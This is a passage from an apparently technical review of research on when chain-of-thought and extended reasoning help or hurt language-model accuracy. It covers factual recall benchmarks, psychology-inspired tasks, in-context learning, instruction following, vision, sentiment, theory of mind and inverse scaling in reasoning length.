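Planning puzzles can take hundreds of dependent steps, but a question such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" takes none. A model can answer at once if it learned in training that Michio Sugeno won, and otherwise it can't work out the answer. "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" requires the model to recall that Picasso died in 1973 before it can look for an album from that year (*The Dark Side of the Moon*). On the expressivity account, step-by-step reasoning should help a little with the second question and hardly at all with the first.

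The award question comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about single facts. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, kept a question only if two people independently gave the same answer and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. They estimate that about 3% of the questions or answers are still faulty. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. The album question comes from FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that often combine several facts. Unless stated otherwise, models in the experiments below answered from memory, without a search tool.

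SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model can give fewer wrong answers without knowing more. The rate of wrong answers was 12.7 percentage points lower for OpenAI's o1-preview than for GPT-4o. Only 4.5 of those points came from more correct answers (42.7% versus 38.2%), and the other 8.2 came from declining to answer more often.

### Longer reasoning

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested whether 14 reasoning models recall more facts when they reason for longer. They raised the reasoning effort of models such as GPT-5 and o4-mini, and gave Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 larger budgets of thinking tokens. With Qwen3 and small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, they added the word "Wait" each time the model tried to stop reasoning, up to 12 times. The prompt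 told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". (GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 got no such instruction, because with it they declined more than 80% of the questions.)

Accuracy hardly changed with more reasoning. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort and scored about the same on SimpleQA, FRAMES and a third test of factual recall. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort and nothing after that. The two Gemini models were the main exception. Their SimpleQA scores rose by more than 6 points as their reasoning budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mostly because the smaller budget cut their reasoning short.

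The share of questions answered wrongly, which Zhao and colleagues call the hallucination ratio, often rose when models reasoned more. On SimpleQA, it rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b as their reasoning grew more than eightfold. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini.

Most of these changes came from the models attempting more or fewer questions; longer reasoning had much less effect on what they could recall. Of the questions that gpt-oss-20b newly got wrong on SimpleQA at high effort, it had declined 95% at low effort. Of the questions that Grok-3 mini stopped getting wrong, it declined 93% and answered only 7% correctly.

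Zhao and colleagues also suggest that models reinforce their own wrong answers as they reason. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b went from proposing that someone "maybe" received an honour in 2005 to treating this as fairly certain, inventing supporting details along the way. The paper reports that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through the model's SimpleQA traces at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort traces were on average more than eight times as long, so the wrong answers probably appeared after more tokens. The model's repeated return to an invented answer is better evidence of this bias than the answer's position in the trace.

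The paper explains the flat accuracy with information theory. Suppose a question has $m$ equally likely answers, and the model's weights contain $I$ bits of information about which one is right. However long the model reasons, its error rate is at least

$$1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 m}$$

With 1,024 possible answers, $\log_2 m$ is 10. If the weights contain 4 bits about the answer, the model must be wrong at least half the time. Reasoning can't supply a fact the model didn't learn in training. But the bound doesn't explain why accuracy levels off when the weights do contain the fact, and it can't be used to work out how many of the missed questions involve facts the weights contain and how many involve facts they lack.

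A search tool removes the limit because the model can bring in new information. When GPT-5 mini could search, longer reasoning raised its accuracy on a test of hard-to-find facts from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not change its accuracy and raised its hallucination ratio by more than 10 points.

### Thinking switched on and off

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared six models with thinking on and off. When thinking was on, they used the lowest effort setting or a small token budget. They counted GPT-5's "minimal" setting, which produced no reasoning tokens, as off.

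| Model | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | FRAMES, correct | FRAMES, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 14.6% → 64.9% | 10.4% → 15.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 22.0% → 47.1% | 61.9% → 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 16.9% → 32.8% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 50.4% → 52.8% | 42.0% → 37.1% |
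| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 8.3% → 17.0% | 64.3% → 37.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8.6% → 18.3% | 37.0% → 34.1% |

The mean gain was 6.7 points on SimpleQA and 18.7 on FRAMES. These gains are consistent with the flat results above, because those comparisons started from models that were already reasoning. GPT-5 doubled its SimpleQA score with an average of only 477 reasoning tokens per question. Reasoning beyond that adds little. V4-Pro's scores on GPQA Diamond followed the same pattern.

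Some of the gain on FRAMES, too, may come from declining fewer questions. GPT-5 declined 75% of them with thinking off and about 20% with thinking on. Among the questions it attempted, accuracy rose from 58% to 81%. If it had attempted as many questions with thinking off as with thinking on, and still got 58% of them right, it would have scored about 47%. So up to 32 points of the 50-point gain could come from attempting more questions. The real figure is probably lower, because a model presumably declines the questions it is least likely to get right.

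Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain on SimpleQA almost disappears under the same calculation. With thinking on, it attempted many more questions, but its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 30% to 32%. On FRAMES, accuracy on attempted questions rose for all six models, by 4 to 34 points. There is therefore stronger evidence that thinking helps models combine facts than that it helps them recall individual facts.

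Claude Sonnet 4 gained least on FRAMES, perhaps because it wrote some of its reasoning in the visible answer when thinking was off. The prompt required only that the answer be on its own line, so the model could write out reasoning first.

Reasoning helped gpt-oss-20b less on trivia than on math. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) compared the model's normal reasoning with an empty reasoning trace. Normal reasoning added 15 points on TriviaQA, an older and easier set of trivia questions, and 55 points on MATH.

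### DeepSeek-V4 and a Chinese test

V4-Pro scored 45.0% on SimpleQA Verified in Non-think mode, 46.2% in High and 57.9% in Max. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points, so the increase from Non-think to High could be noise, but the increase from High to Max is too large to be. In mathematics, V4-Pro made nearly all of its gain between Non-think and High. V4-Flash improved more evenly on SimpleQA Verified, from 23.1% to 28.9% and then 34.1%.

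These results are an exception to the finding that longer reasoning doesn't improve recall. Length may not be the only cause of the increase, since Max mode is also trained differently and instructed to use maximum effort. DeepSeek doesn't report how often the models declined to answer, so some of the increase may come from attempting more questions.

Model size mattered more than reasoning for factual recall. The larger V4-Pro scored 45.0% in Non-think mode, while the smaller V4-Flash scored 34.1% in Max mode. On the HMMT mathematics problems, V4-Flash in High mode scored 91.9%, almost three times V4-Pro's score in Non-think mode. Reasoning can make up for a model's smaller size in mathematics but not in factual recall, because a smaller model stores fewer facts and reasoning can't supply the missing ones.

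*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions built from chains of three or six facts. One question asks for the year of death of the Russian scientist who won a Nobel Prize in physics in the year Vladimir Putin was first elected president. The model has to recall that Putin was first elected in 2000, that Zhores Alferov won the prize that year, and that Alferov died in 2019. To separate recalling facts from combining them, the researchers also asked each part on its own, supplying the right answer to the previous part.

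Turning on thinking in four Qwen3 models raised accuracy by an average of 13.0 points on the three-fact questions, but by only 3.3 points on their parts. On the six-fact questions, the gains were 16.9 and 5.6 points. Because one wrong part usually makes the final answer wrong, better recall of the parts explains some of the improvement on the whole questions, but not all of it. For the largest model, accuracy on the parts of three-fact questions rose from 72.5% to 74.4%. If the parts were independent, this would raise the chance of getting all three right by about 3 points, but accuracy on the whole questions rose by 11.7. Most of that gain must come from something other than better recall of each fact, most likely from writing down one answer before recalling the next, as Prystawski and colleagues' account predicts.

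### How thinking helps a model remember

Thinking sometimes helps a model recall a single fact, even though there is nothing to work out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by separating the facts a model has stored from those it can recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that preceded it in the original passage. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, including two that reversed the direction. For example, a model may be able to name the club where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club.

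GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. It recovered no more than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This may be why the two Qwen3 models gained nothing on SimpleQA, where they scored about 4%. They had probably never stored most of the answers.

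One proposed explanation is that reasoning gives the model extra computation. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA Verified, the model scored 20.6% with thinking off, 26.2% with this filler and about 28% with its own reasoning. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so being in thinking mode doesn't explain the whole gain. More filler helped up to about 2,048 tokens and then became less useful.

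This seems to conflict with the finding that a row of dots did not help LaMDA solve word problems. But LaMDA had no training in extended reasoning. Word problems also require intermediate results, whereas recalling a fact may benefit from extra parallel computation alone.

The content of the reasoning can also help. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each trace, removed those that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. For example, it named the wrong person when asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly after reading a list of the first nine. They call this factual priming, after the way one idea brings related ones to mind in people. Counting may have helped as much as association in the Nepal example, but the comparison with filler covers 1,000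 questions from each of two datasets.

One risk of priming is that the model may recall related facts wrongly. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one error. Harder questions probably cause errors in both the recalled facts and the answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared traces for the same question. They fitted a line predicting the accuracy of traces with errors from the accuracy of traces without them, and found a slope of 0.84. They interpret a slope below 1 as harm from the errors, but random variation between small samples of traces would also lower the slope. The evidence therefore suggests, but does not establish, that wrong intermediate facts cause wrong answers.

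A third possibility is that the model lists candidate answers and recognises the right one. Gekhman and colleagues saw such lists in the traces but didn't test their effect. Calderon and colleagues offer indirect support. They found that models had more trouble with reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from four options. A model that can recognise an answer it can't produce would benefit from generating several candidates and checking them. But checking from memory can also confirm a mistake, as it did when gpt-oss-20b invented evidence for the 2005 honour.

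Training can improve recall without making a model reason much longer. Ma and Hewitt rewarded gpt-oss-20b for correct answers on TriviaQA, and its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its average reasoning trace grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often stated the right answer sooner. On SimpleQA, its score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, presumably because it had stored few of the answers.

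*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can train a model to answer directly and reliably with facts it previously recalled only occasionally. The training adds no new knowledge, so it works only if the model already finds the right answer sometimes. Better training of direct answers may therefore provide some of the gain that thinking gives on single facts, which was not true of composing permutations.

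## Judgement and perception tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning clearly lowers accuracy on some tasks that call for judgement or perception, though it seldom stops a model from recalling a fact. Mehrafarin and Konstas saw hints of lower accuracy on Movie Recommendation and Ruin Names. The largest losses come from experiments motivated by the question of when thinking in words makes people perform worse.

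### Six tasks borrowed from psychology

In a 1990 experiment, people watched a video of a bank robbery and later tried to pick out the robber from eight similar faces. Of those who first spent five minutes writing a description of him, 38% chose the right face, compared with 64% of those who spent the time on something unrelated. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, asked whether such results predict where a chain of thought will make a model perform worse. A chain of thought also puts thinking into words, so a weakness that comes from language or from the task itself should affect models too. They don't claim that models think as people do, and they didn't expect models to share human weaknesses with other causes, such as limited memory. They chose six tasks on which deliberation makes people perform worse,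 built larger versions, and tested models on them with direct and step-by-step prompts. The table shows results for the three models tested on all six tasks.

| Task, direct → with steps | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string fits a hidden grammar | 87.5% → 64.4% | 70.7% → 62.7% | 65.9% → 67.7% |
| Find the same face among five | 64.0% → 51.2% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 97.8% → 94.8% |
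| Learn ten labels with exceptions (passes needed, fewer is better) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Spot a contradiction | 53.2% → 93.9% | 62.7% → 58.8% | 65.2% → 67.5% |
| Match water levels in two tilted glasses | 38% → 40% | 42% → 38% | 42% → 38% |
| Choose the best of four apartments (easiest version) | 80% → 87% | 72% → 84% | 81% → 95% |

### Letter strings from a hidden grammar

The grammar in the first task is a network of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. Any route from start to finish spells a valid string. People who study such strings can often tell which new strings are valid without being able to explain how. In some experiments, but not all, they did worse when told to look for the rules.

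Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars. For each one, the model saw 15 valid strings and judged 44 new ones, half of them valid and half with one letter changed. In one prompt, the examples included FDXDC, DGBDC, FDQXDC and FDMQUQC, and the new string was DGBDQC, which is valid. In its chain of thought, GPT-4o listed the letters it had seen in each position and rejected the string for having only six letters, wrongly stating that all the examples had seven (FDXDC has five).

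A better clue is which letters follow one another. All five neighbouring pairs in DGBDQC (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) occur in the examples. Changing the second D to an X would create two pairs, BX and XQ, that occur in none of them. No single pair is conclusive, but together they are strong evidence. One explanation for the lower accuracy is therefore that a model can weigh many weak cues at once when it answers directly, but picks out the few that are easy to name, such as length, when it reasons step by step.

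Liu and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4o to use neighbouring pairs in its reasoning, but its accuracy with a chain of thought was still only 68.4%. The task also seems possible to describe in words. A short program could list the pairs in the examples and check each new string against them, so the task is close to what Sprague and colleagues call symbolic. GPT-4o may have been bad at carrying out the check in writing. If so, a model that executes steps more reliably could gain from reasoning here.

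The best-known result, a drop of 36.3 points, compares two different models. On a random subset of 440 strings, GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers and o1-preview scored 57.7%. Users can't turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so its accuracy without reasoning is unknown. GPT-4o scored 62.5% with a chain of thought on what appears to be the same subset, a loss of 31.5 points within one model. That is still very large for a yes/no task. If GPT-4o guessed at random whenever it couldn't tell, these scores would mean it could judge 88% of the strings when answering directly and only 25% with a chain of thought.

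The other models lost much less. On the full set, Llama 3.1 70B lost 8.8 percentage points, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 6, three other Llama models lost about 2 each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 1.8. Accuracy had little room to fall for most of these models, since none scored above 71% when answering directly and guessing gives 50%. Still, the large losses come from only two models, both made by one company. For GPT-4o at least, the loss persisted when the sampling temperature changed. It also persisted on simpler grammars, at 12 percentage points with five nodes and 17 with four. It disappeared only with three nodes, where the model made no mistakes either way.

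*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to tests of implicit bias, which may depend on the same kind of learned association. On these tests, a weaker influence from such associations would be an improvement.

### Faces and vehicles

The face task used 500 sets of faces made by an image generator. The faces in each set matched the same description of age, sex, ethnicity, eyes and hair, so words alone could not distinguish them. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested did worse with a chain of thought, but two of them scored below the 20% expected from guessing with or without it, so their results are little evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate more than doubled, from 2.2% to 5.2%.

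If the loss comes from the difficulty of describing faces, it should shrink when a few words are enough to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 sets of faces with different descriptions, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 32% with chain of thought, a much larger loss than before. They take this as evidence that the effect is general, but it also counts against verbal overshadowing as the cause, because chain of thought did the most harm where describing the faces should have helped. In case GPT-4o had mixed up the numbering of the images, they also asked it whether two pictures showed the same person. Accuracy fell from 72% to 62%, but with 100 questions that difference could be chance.

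In the third task, a model sorts ten vehicles into class A and class B, one at a time, and learns after each answer whether it was right. Each vehicle has a descriptor, such as "drives on glaciers", that suggests a cold or a warm climate, and the climate matches the class for about eight of the ten vehicles. Each vehicle also has a unique licence plate. The model goes through the shuffled list up to 15 times with all the earlier answers and corrections in its prompt, so from the second pass it could classify every vehicle correctly by looking up its plate.

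With direct answers, GPT-4o usually sorted all ten items correctly by the second or third pass. With a chain of thought, it did better on the first pass, when a general rule is the best anyone can do, but then stayed at about eight out of ten. People who try to explain the classes make the same mistake of keeping a rule that has exceptions.

But a preference for simple rules doesn't fully explain the result. In one variation, Liu and colleagues replaced the plate number with a plate type, 0 or 1, that matched the class perfectly. The simplest rule was now correct, yet with a chain of thought GPT-4o failed to sort the whole list within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials. It seems to have preferred the feature with an obvious meaning. In another variation, they told GPT-4o to concentrate on the plates and look for the same plate among earlier vehicles, and it then succeeded on the second pass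 every time, with or without a chain of thought. GPT-4o can therefore solve this task with written steps, and the loss came from the strategy it adopted when it reasoned freely.

### Human weaknesses that models don't share

On the other three tasks, reasoning had mixed effects or helped. One task asks whether two statements contradict each other, such as "If A, then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". People who first explain how both statements could be true become worse at noticing that they can't be. On the two larger sets of problems, GPT-4o was barely better than chance when it answered directly but got about 94% right with step-by-step reasoning. Liu and colleagues point out that the human participants had no training in logic, while the models' training data includes a great deal of it. Even so, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the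 best at answering directly, scored between 4 and 8 points lower on those sets when they reasoned first.

People judge the water levels in tilted glasses better when they imagine the movement than when they reason about it. Models have no experience of tilting a glass, and step-by-step reasoning did not significantly change the accuracy of any of the five tested.

The apartment task overloads human memory. In the original experiment, people saw 48 statements for four seconds each and chose better after a distraction than after deliberating. The models had 80 statements about each apartment, but these stayed in the prompt, so the models could add up the good and bad points as they reasoned. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 10 to 14 percentage points at every level of difficulty. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest level, but largely because it often gave no answer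 after its reasoning, so most of that drop doesn't measure how well it judges apartments.

Reasoning lowered accuracy on three of Liu and colleagues' six tasks, which is a high rate. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's study, both models lost accuracy on only two of 25. Liu and colleagues also drew 100,000 random samples of 50 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues' results, and no sample had an average loss as large as that in their own 50 comparisons. This resampling exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because their comparisons come from only six tasks and are far from independent. Still, psychology seems to be a better guide to where reasoning will fail than picking benchmarks at random.

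### Text between the examples and the answer

The grammar and vehicle tasks both require a model to learn from examples in its prompt. A chain of thought puts several hundred words between those examples and the answer, which might weaken their influence. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined this on nine datasets. In each, a model sees a few inputs and outputs that follow one rule, then must give the output for a new input. The data include coloured grids from ARC-AGI, lists of numbers, and sentences to translate into an artificial language. Across 16 models, direct answers were 5.1 points more accurate than step-by-step ones. On the two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of examples, the gap widened as they added more.

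To separate the effect of distance from the effect of reasoning, they had six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer. They also moved the model's own reasoning to a position before the examples, so that the answer followed the examples directly, and accuracy rose. Both results support the idea that the chain dilutes the examples. (Filler helped Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts, but those answers came from the model's weights and not from examples earlier in the prompt.)

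The content of the reasoning must also lower accuracy, because distance can't explain the whole drop. On two datasets, reciting filler did less harm than reasoning, even when the filler was longer, and models still scored below their direct answers when the reasoning came before the examples. When Zheng and colleagues asked models to state the rule, the models often got it wrong. On one of the translation datasets, models both stated and applied the right rule on only 5.3% of problems, but with a chain of thought they got 16.7% of the answers right. Many of those correct answers must have come from the same unwritten pattern-matching that produces direct answers, despite a mistaken explanation.

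A model that can propose a rule, test it on the examples and revise it should be less affected by this. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, compared with 26.5% for DeepSeek-V3 answering directly. Extended reasoning therefore eliminated the loss but barely improved on direct answers, while using about 13 times as many tokens. Two other reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, did much worse than V3. These scores are old, and newer models have nearly solved ARC-AGI-1, presumably with reasoning, so any remaining loss there must be small.

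### Instructions that models forget

Dilution might also explain why reasoning makes models worse at following instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. They report that a step-by-step prompt lowered the scores of 13 models on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench, where instructions depend on one another.

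| Model | IFEval, direct → with steps | ComplexBench, direct → with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% → 59.0% | 55.8% → 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% → 77.3% | 66.8% → 60.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% → 79.5% | 67.5% → 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% → 84.3% | 71.2% → 71.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% → 90.2% | 69.8% → 67.0% |

The two newest models in the table lost less than a point on IFEval. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points below V3 on the same test, similar to the loss DeepSeek itself reported.

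The researchers read the responses in which reasoning changed the outcome. Reasoning helped with instructions that require planning, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content but missed a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation or translation that the instructions ruled out. The researchers also measured the models' attention to the instructions while writing the answer, and found that it was lower after a chain of thought. Some decrease is inevitable, because attention weights add up to one and a chain of thought adds more text to spread them over. The measurement therefore fits the dilution account but doesn't establish that lower attention caused the mistakes.

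Another result in the same work suggests that what a model reasons about matters more than how much it writes. When models reviewed and corrected a draft, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% on IFEval and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74.3%, compared with 85.2% and 63.6% for direct answers. These scores rose although a review puts even more text between the instructions and the final answer. On ComplexBench, however, reviewing lowered V3's score to 65.2%, perhaps because conditional instructions are harder to check.

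### Locating and counting objects in images

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct and step-by-step prompts on 12 kinds of task with images, using 14 models that had not been trained to reason. Step-by-step prompts lowered average accuracy by 4.6 points on visual grounding (marking where a described object is), 4.8 on counting objects and 3.3 on questions that combine an image with outside knowledge. They raised it by 6.1 points on mathematics, 2.9 on science and 4.9 on comparing several images.

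Counting objects listed in a text is one of the tasks on which Mehrafarin and Konstas found very large gains from step-by-step reasoning. Counting objects in an image takes the same steps, but the model must first identify each object correctly, and writing more doesn't help it do that.

Jin and colleagues suggest that models use the image less and less as they reason. GPT-4.1 labelled each tenth of the reasoning traces, and remarks about rechecking the image became rarer toward the end, while remarks about rechecking the argument peaked in the middle. Attention to the image also declined. However, these measurements come largely from mathematics and logic problems, and a chain of thought raises accuracy on mathematics, so using the image less can't always be harmful. It is presumably harmful when the answer depends on a detail that the model hasn't put into words, such as the exact edge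 of an object.

### Sentiment labels

Sentiment analysis sorts texts by the feeling they express. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) reports that reasoning lowers scores on this task by up to 19.9 points for film reviews with two possible labels. The score is F1, which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the model finds. That loss is the gap between the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, at 78.0, and DeepSeek-V3, at 97.9, when the prompt contained no examples. With examples, both scored 99.3. R1 can evidently tell a good review from a bad one, so its low score most likely came from giving answers in the wrong form, which examples would fix by showing the model what to write.

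A cleaner comparison in the same work tests seven models from the Qwen3, Granite and Magistral families with thinking on and off. The averages below are calculated from the individual scores.

| Possible labels | Mean change with thinking, no examples | Mean change, best number of examples for each mode |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (film reviews) | +0.5 points | −0.3 points |
| 5 (product reviews) | +0.5 points | −3.0 points |
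| 27 (emotions in online comments) | +4.3 points | +3.4 points |

Thinking made almost no difference with two labels, where scores of 95–98% left little room for improvement. With five labels, its effect ranged from a loss of 10.2 points for the smallest Granite model to a gain of 12.2 points for Magistral. With 27 labels, thinking helped six of the seven models, and Magistral gained 16 points when given no examples.

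Huang and Wang attribute the losses to over-deliberation. A model may dwell on a weak subplot in a clearly positive review and choose the wrong label, whereas telling disappointment from sadness requires weighing small differences. The larger gain with 27 labels also agrees with Nadgir and colleagues' theory that splitting up a choice helps most when there are many options. However, the three datasets also differ in subject and style, so the number of labels may not be the only cause. The emotion results fit poorly with the claim that words summarise weak cues badly, because the cues are subtle and reasoning still helps.

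### Working out what other people believe

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning on three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states, and ToMATO uses conversations between characters. HiToM uses stories in which some characters lie, and has questions about nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla believes. The two Qwen3 rows show the same model with thinking off and on.

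| Without → with reasoning | ToMBench | ToMATO | HiToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 79.7% → 81.8% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 60.7% → 74.7% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 79.7% → 80.3% | 82.2% → 79.2% | 60.7% → 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 76.3% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 69.4% → 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.4% → 72.9% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 55.8% → 48.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% → 77.5% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 58.6% → 68.0% |

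Reasoning models scored higher in every pair on ToMBench and lower in every pair on ToMATO. Results this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the differences are small. Elsewhere in the same work, the HiToM scores for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B without reasoning are 3 and 6 points lower than in the table, so changes in the setup can shift scores by as much as most of the gaps on ToMATO.

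The large losses on HiToM may be due to a limit on output length. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. R1's wrong answers cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about the length of 2,048 tokens of English, so R1 may never have finished many of them. When the researchers instead stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score with thinking off. The limit may not explain everything, since o3 also lost accuracy on HiToM as its reasoning effort rose. Still, some reasoning clearly helps on this test, which requires tracking nested beliefs one level at a time. A plain step-by-step prompt raised V3's score by 6 points and Qwen3-32B's by 12.

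### Which losses newer models still show

The evidence varies in age. The comparisons on theory of mind, sentiment and images include models from 2025, such as o3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1. Those on instruction-following and learning from examples include no models later than early 2025, and by then reasoning lowered accuracy very little for some of the strongest models. The grammar, face and vehicle results, which are the most striking, come only from 2024 models, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the grammar test on a later model.

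Newer evidence suggests that reasoning can still lower accuracy. *BrainBench* (2026), which tests models including Claude Opus 4.6 on commonsense questions, reports that extended thinking helps with questions about what a speaker intends, because the model reconsiders an overly literal reading. It can hurt on questions about everyday physics or the scope of a word, where the model's first answer is sometimes right but it changes that answer while reasoning. For the grammar task, the most informative experiment would be to have a current model judge the same 4,400 strings with thinking on and with single-word answers. This would be easy to run and would show whether written reasoning is unsuited to the task or GPT-4o was just bad at it.

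## Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

On the grammar and face tasks, GPT-4o did worse with a chain of thought than with none. Separately, a reasoning model can do worse when it reasons for longer, even on a test where some reasoning helps. For example, a model might score 40% without reasoning, 70% after 2,000 tokens and 60% after 10,000. Researchers call the drop from 70% to 60% inverse scaling in reasoning length.

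### Requested length and natural length

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy in nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In the controlled set-up, the prompt told the model to use its full token budget, except with OpenAI's models, where they changed the effort setting instead. In the natural set-up, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and left the length to the model. They sampled five answers to each question, sorted them by length, and compared accuracy at each rank from shortest to longest.

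*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models reason longer on harder problems, so a comparison across questions would confuse length with difficulty. Sorting the answers within each question avoids this problem. But the natural set-up still can't show that longer reasoning causes errors, because making an error can also lead a model to reason longer.

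Suppose a model finds the right approach in 80% of its attempts and finishes quickly. In the other 20%, it misreads a clue, runs into contradictions, writes three times as much and gets the answer wrong. The chance that the longest of five answers is a bad attempt is

$$1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$$

while the shortest is almost never one. Accuracy would fall from nearly 100% for the shortest answers to 33% for the longest, yet cutting the bad attempts short would not have saved any of them.

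The controlled set-up gives better evidence about causes because the experimenter chooses the budget. But telling the model to think as hard as possible about a trivial question may suggest that there is a catch, so Gema and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model it didn't need to use the whole budget.

### Counting two games

In the simplest task, a model has to count two things. In one prompt, you have a board game and a video game. The prompt also includes irrelevant details, such as a 13% probability that the games are imported and a friend's opinion that you are unlikely to have more than 38 games. The correct answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 answered correctly without extended reasoning. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it considered 2 more than once but settled on 26, because 13 × 2 is an even number below 38.

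Opus 4's accuracy on these questions fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both set-ups as it reasoned for longer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractors, but only in the natural set-up. It showed no clear trend when the researchers requested longer reasoning, so much of the 40-point drop may come from attempts that ran long because the reasoning was confused. Opus 4's smaller drop is better evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy, particularly as the Claude models also became less accurate under the gentler prompt.

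The table summarises the trends on this task and the others.

| Task | Longer reasoning on request | Longer answers among five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | Claude models fall; o3 and o3-mini stay flat; Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B rise | Claude models, o4-mini, R1 and both Qwen models fall; o3 and o3-mini stay nearly flat |
| Counting, Python distractors | Claude models fall; OpenAI models rise | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 fall; most others show little change |
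| Predicting grades, no examples | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 get worse; Qwen3-32B gets better | Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini get worse; most others show no clear trend |
| Predicting grades, with examples | Only o3-mini gets worse | Only o3-mini gets worse |
| Zebra puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini rise overall; most others show no clear trend | All nine models fall |

Some of these trends start from no reasoning, so they mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of reasoning for longer. On the counting task, for example, the Qwen models' accuracy rose between no reasoning and a short trace, then levelled off.

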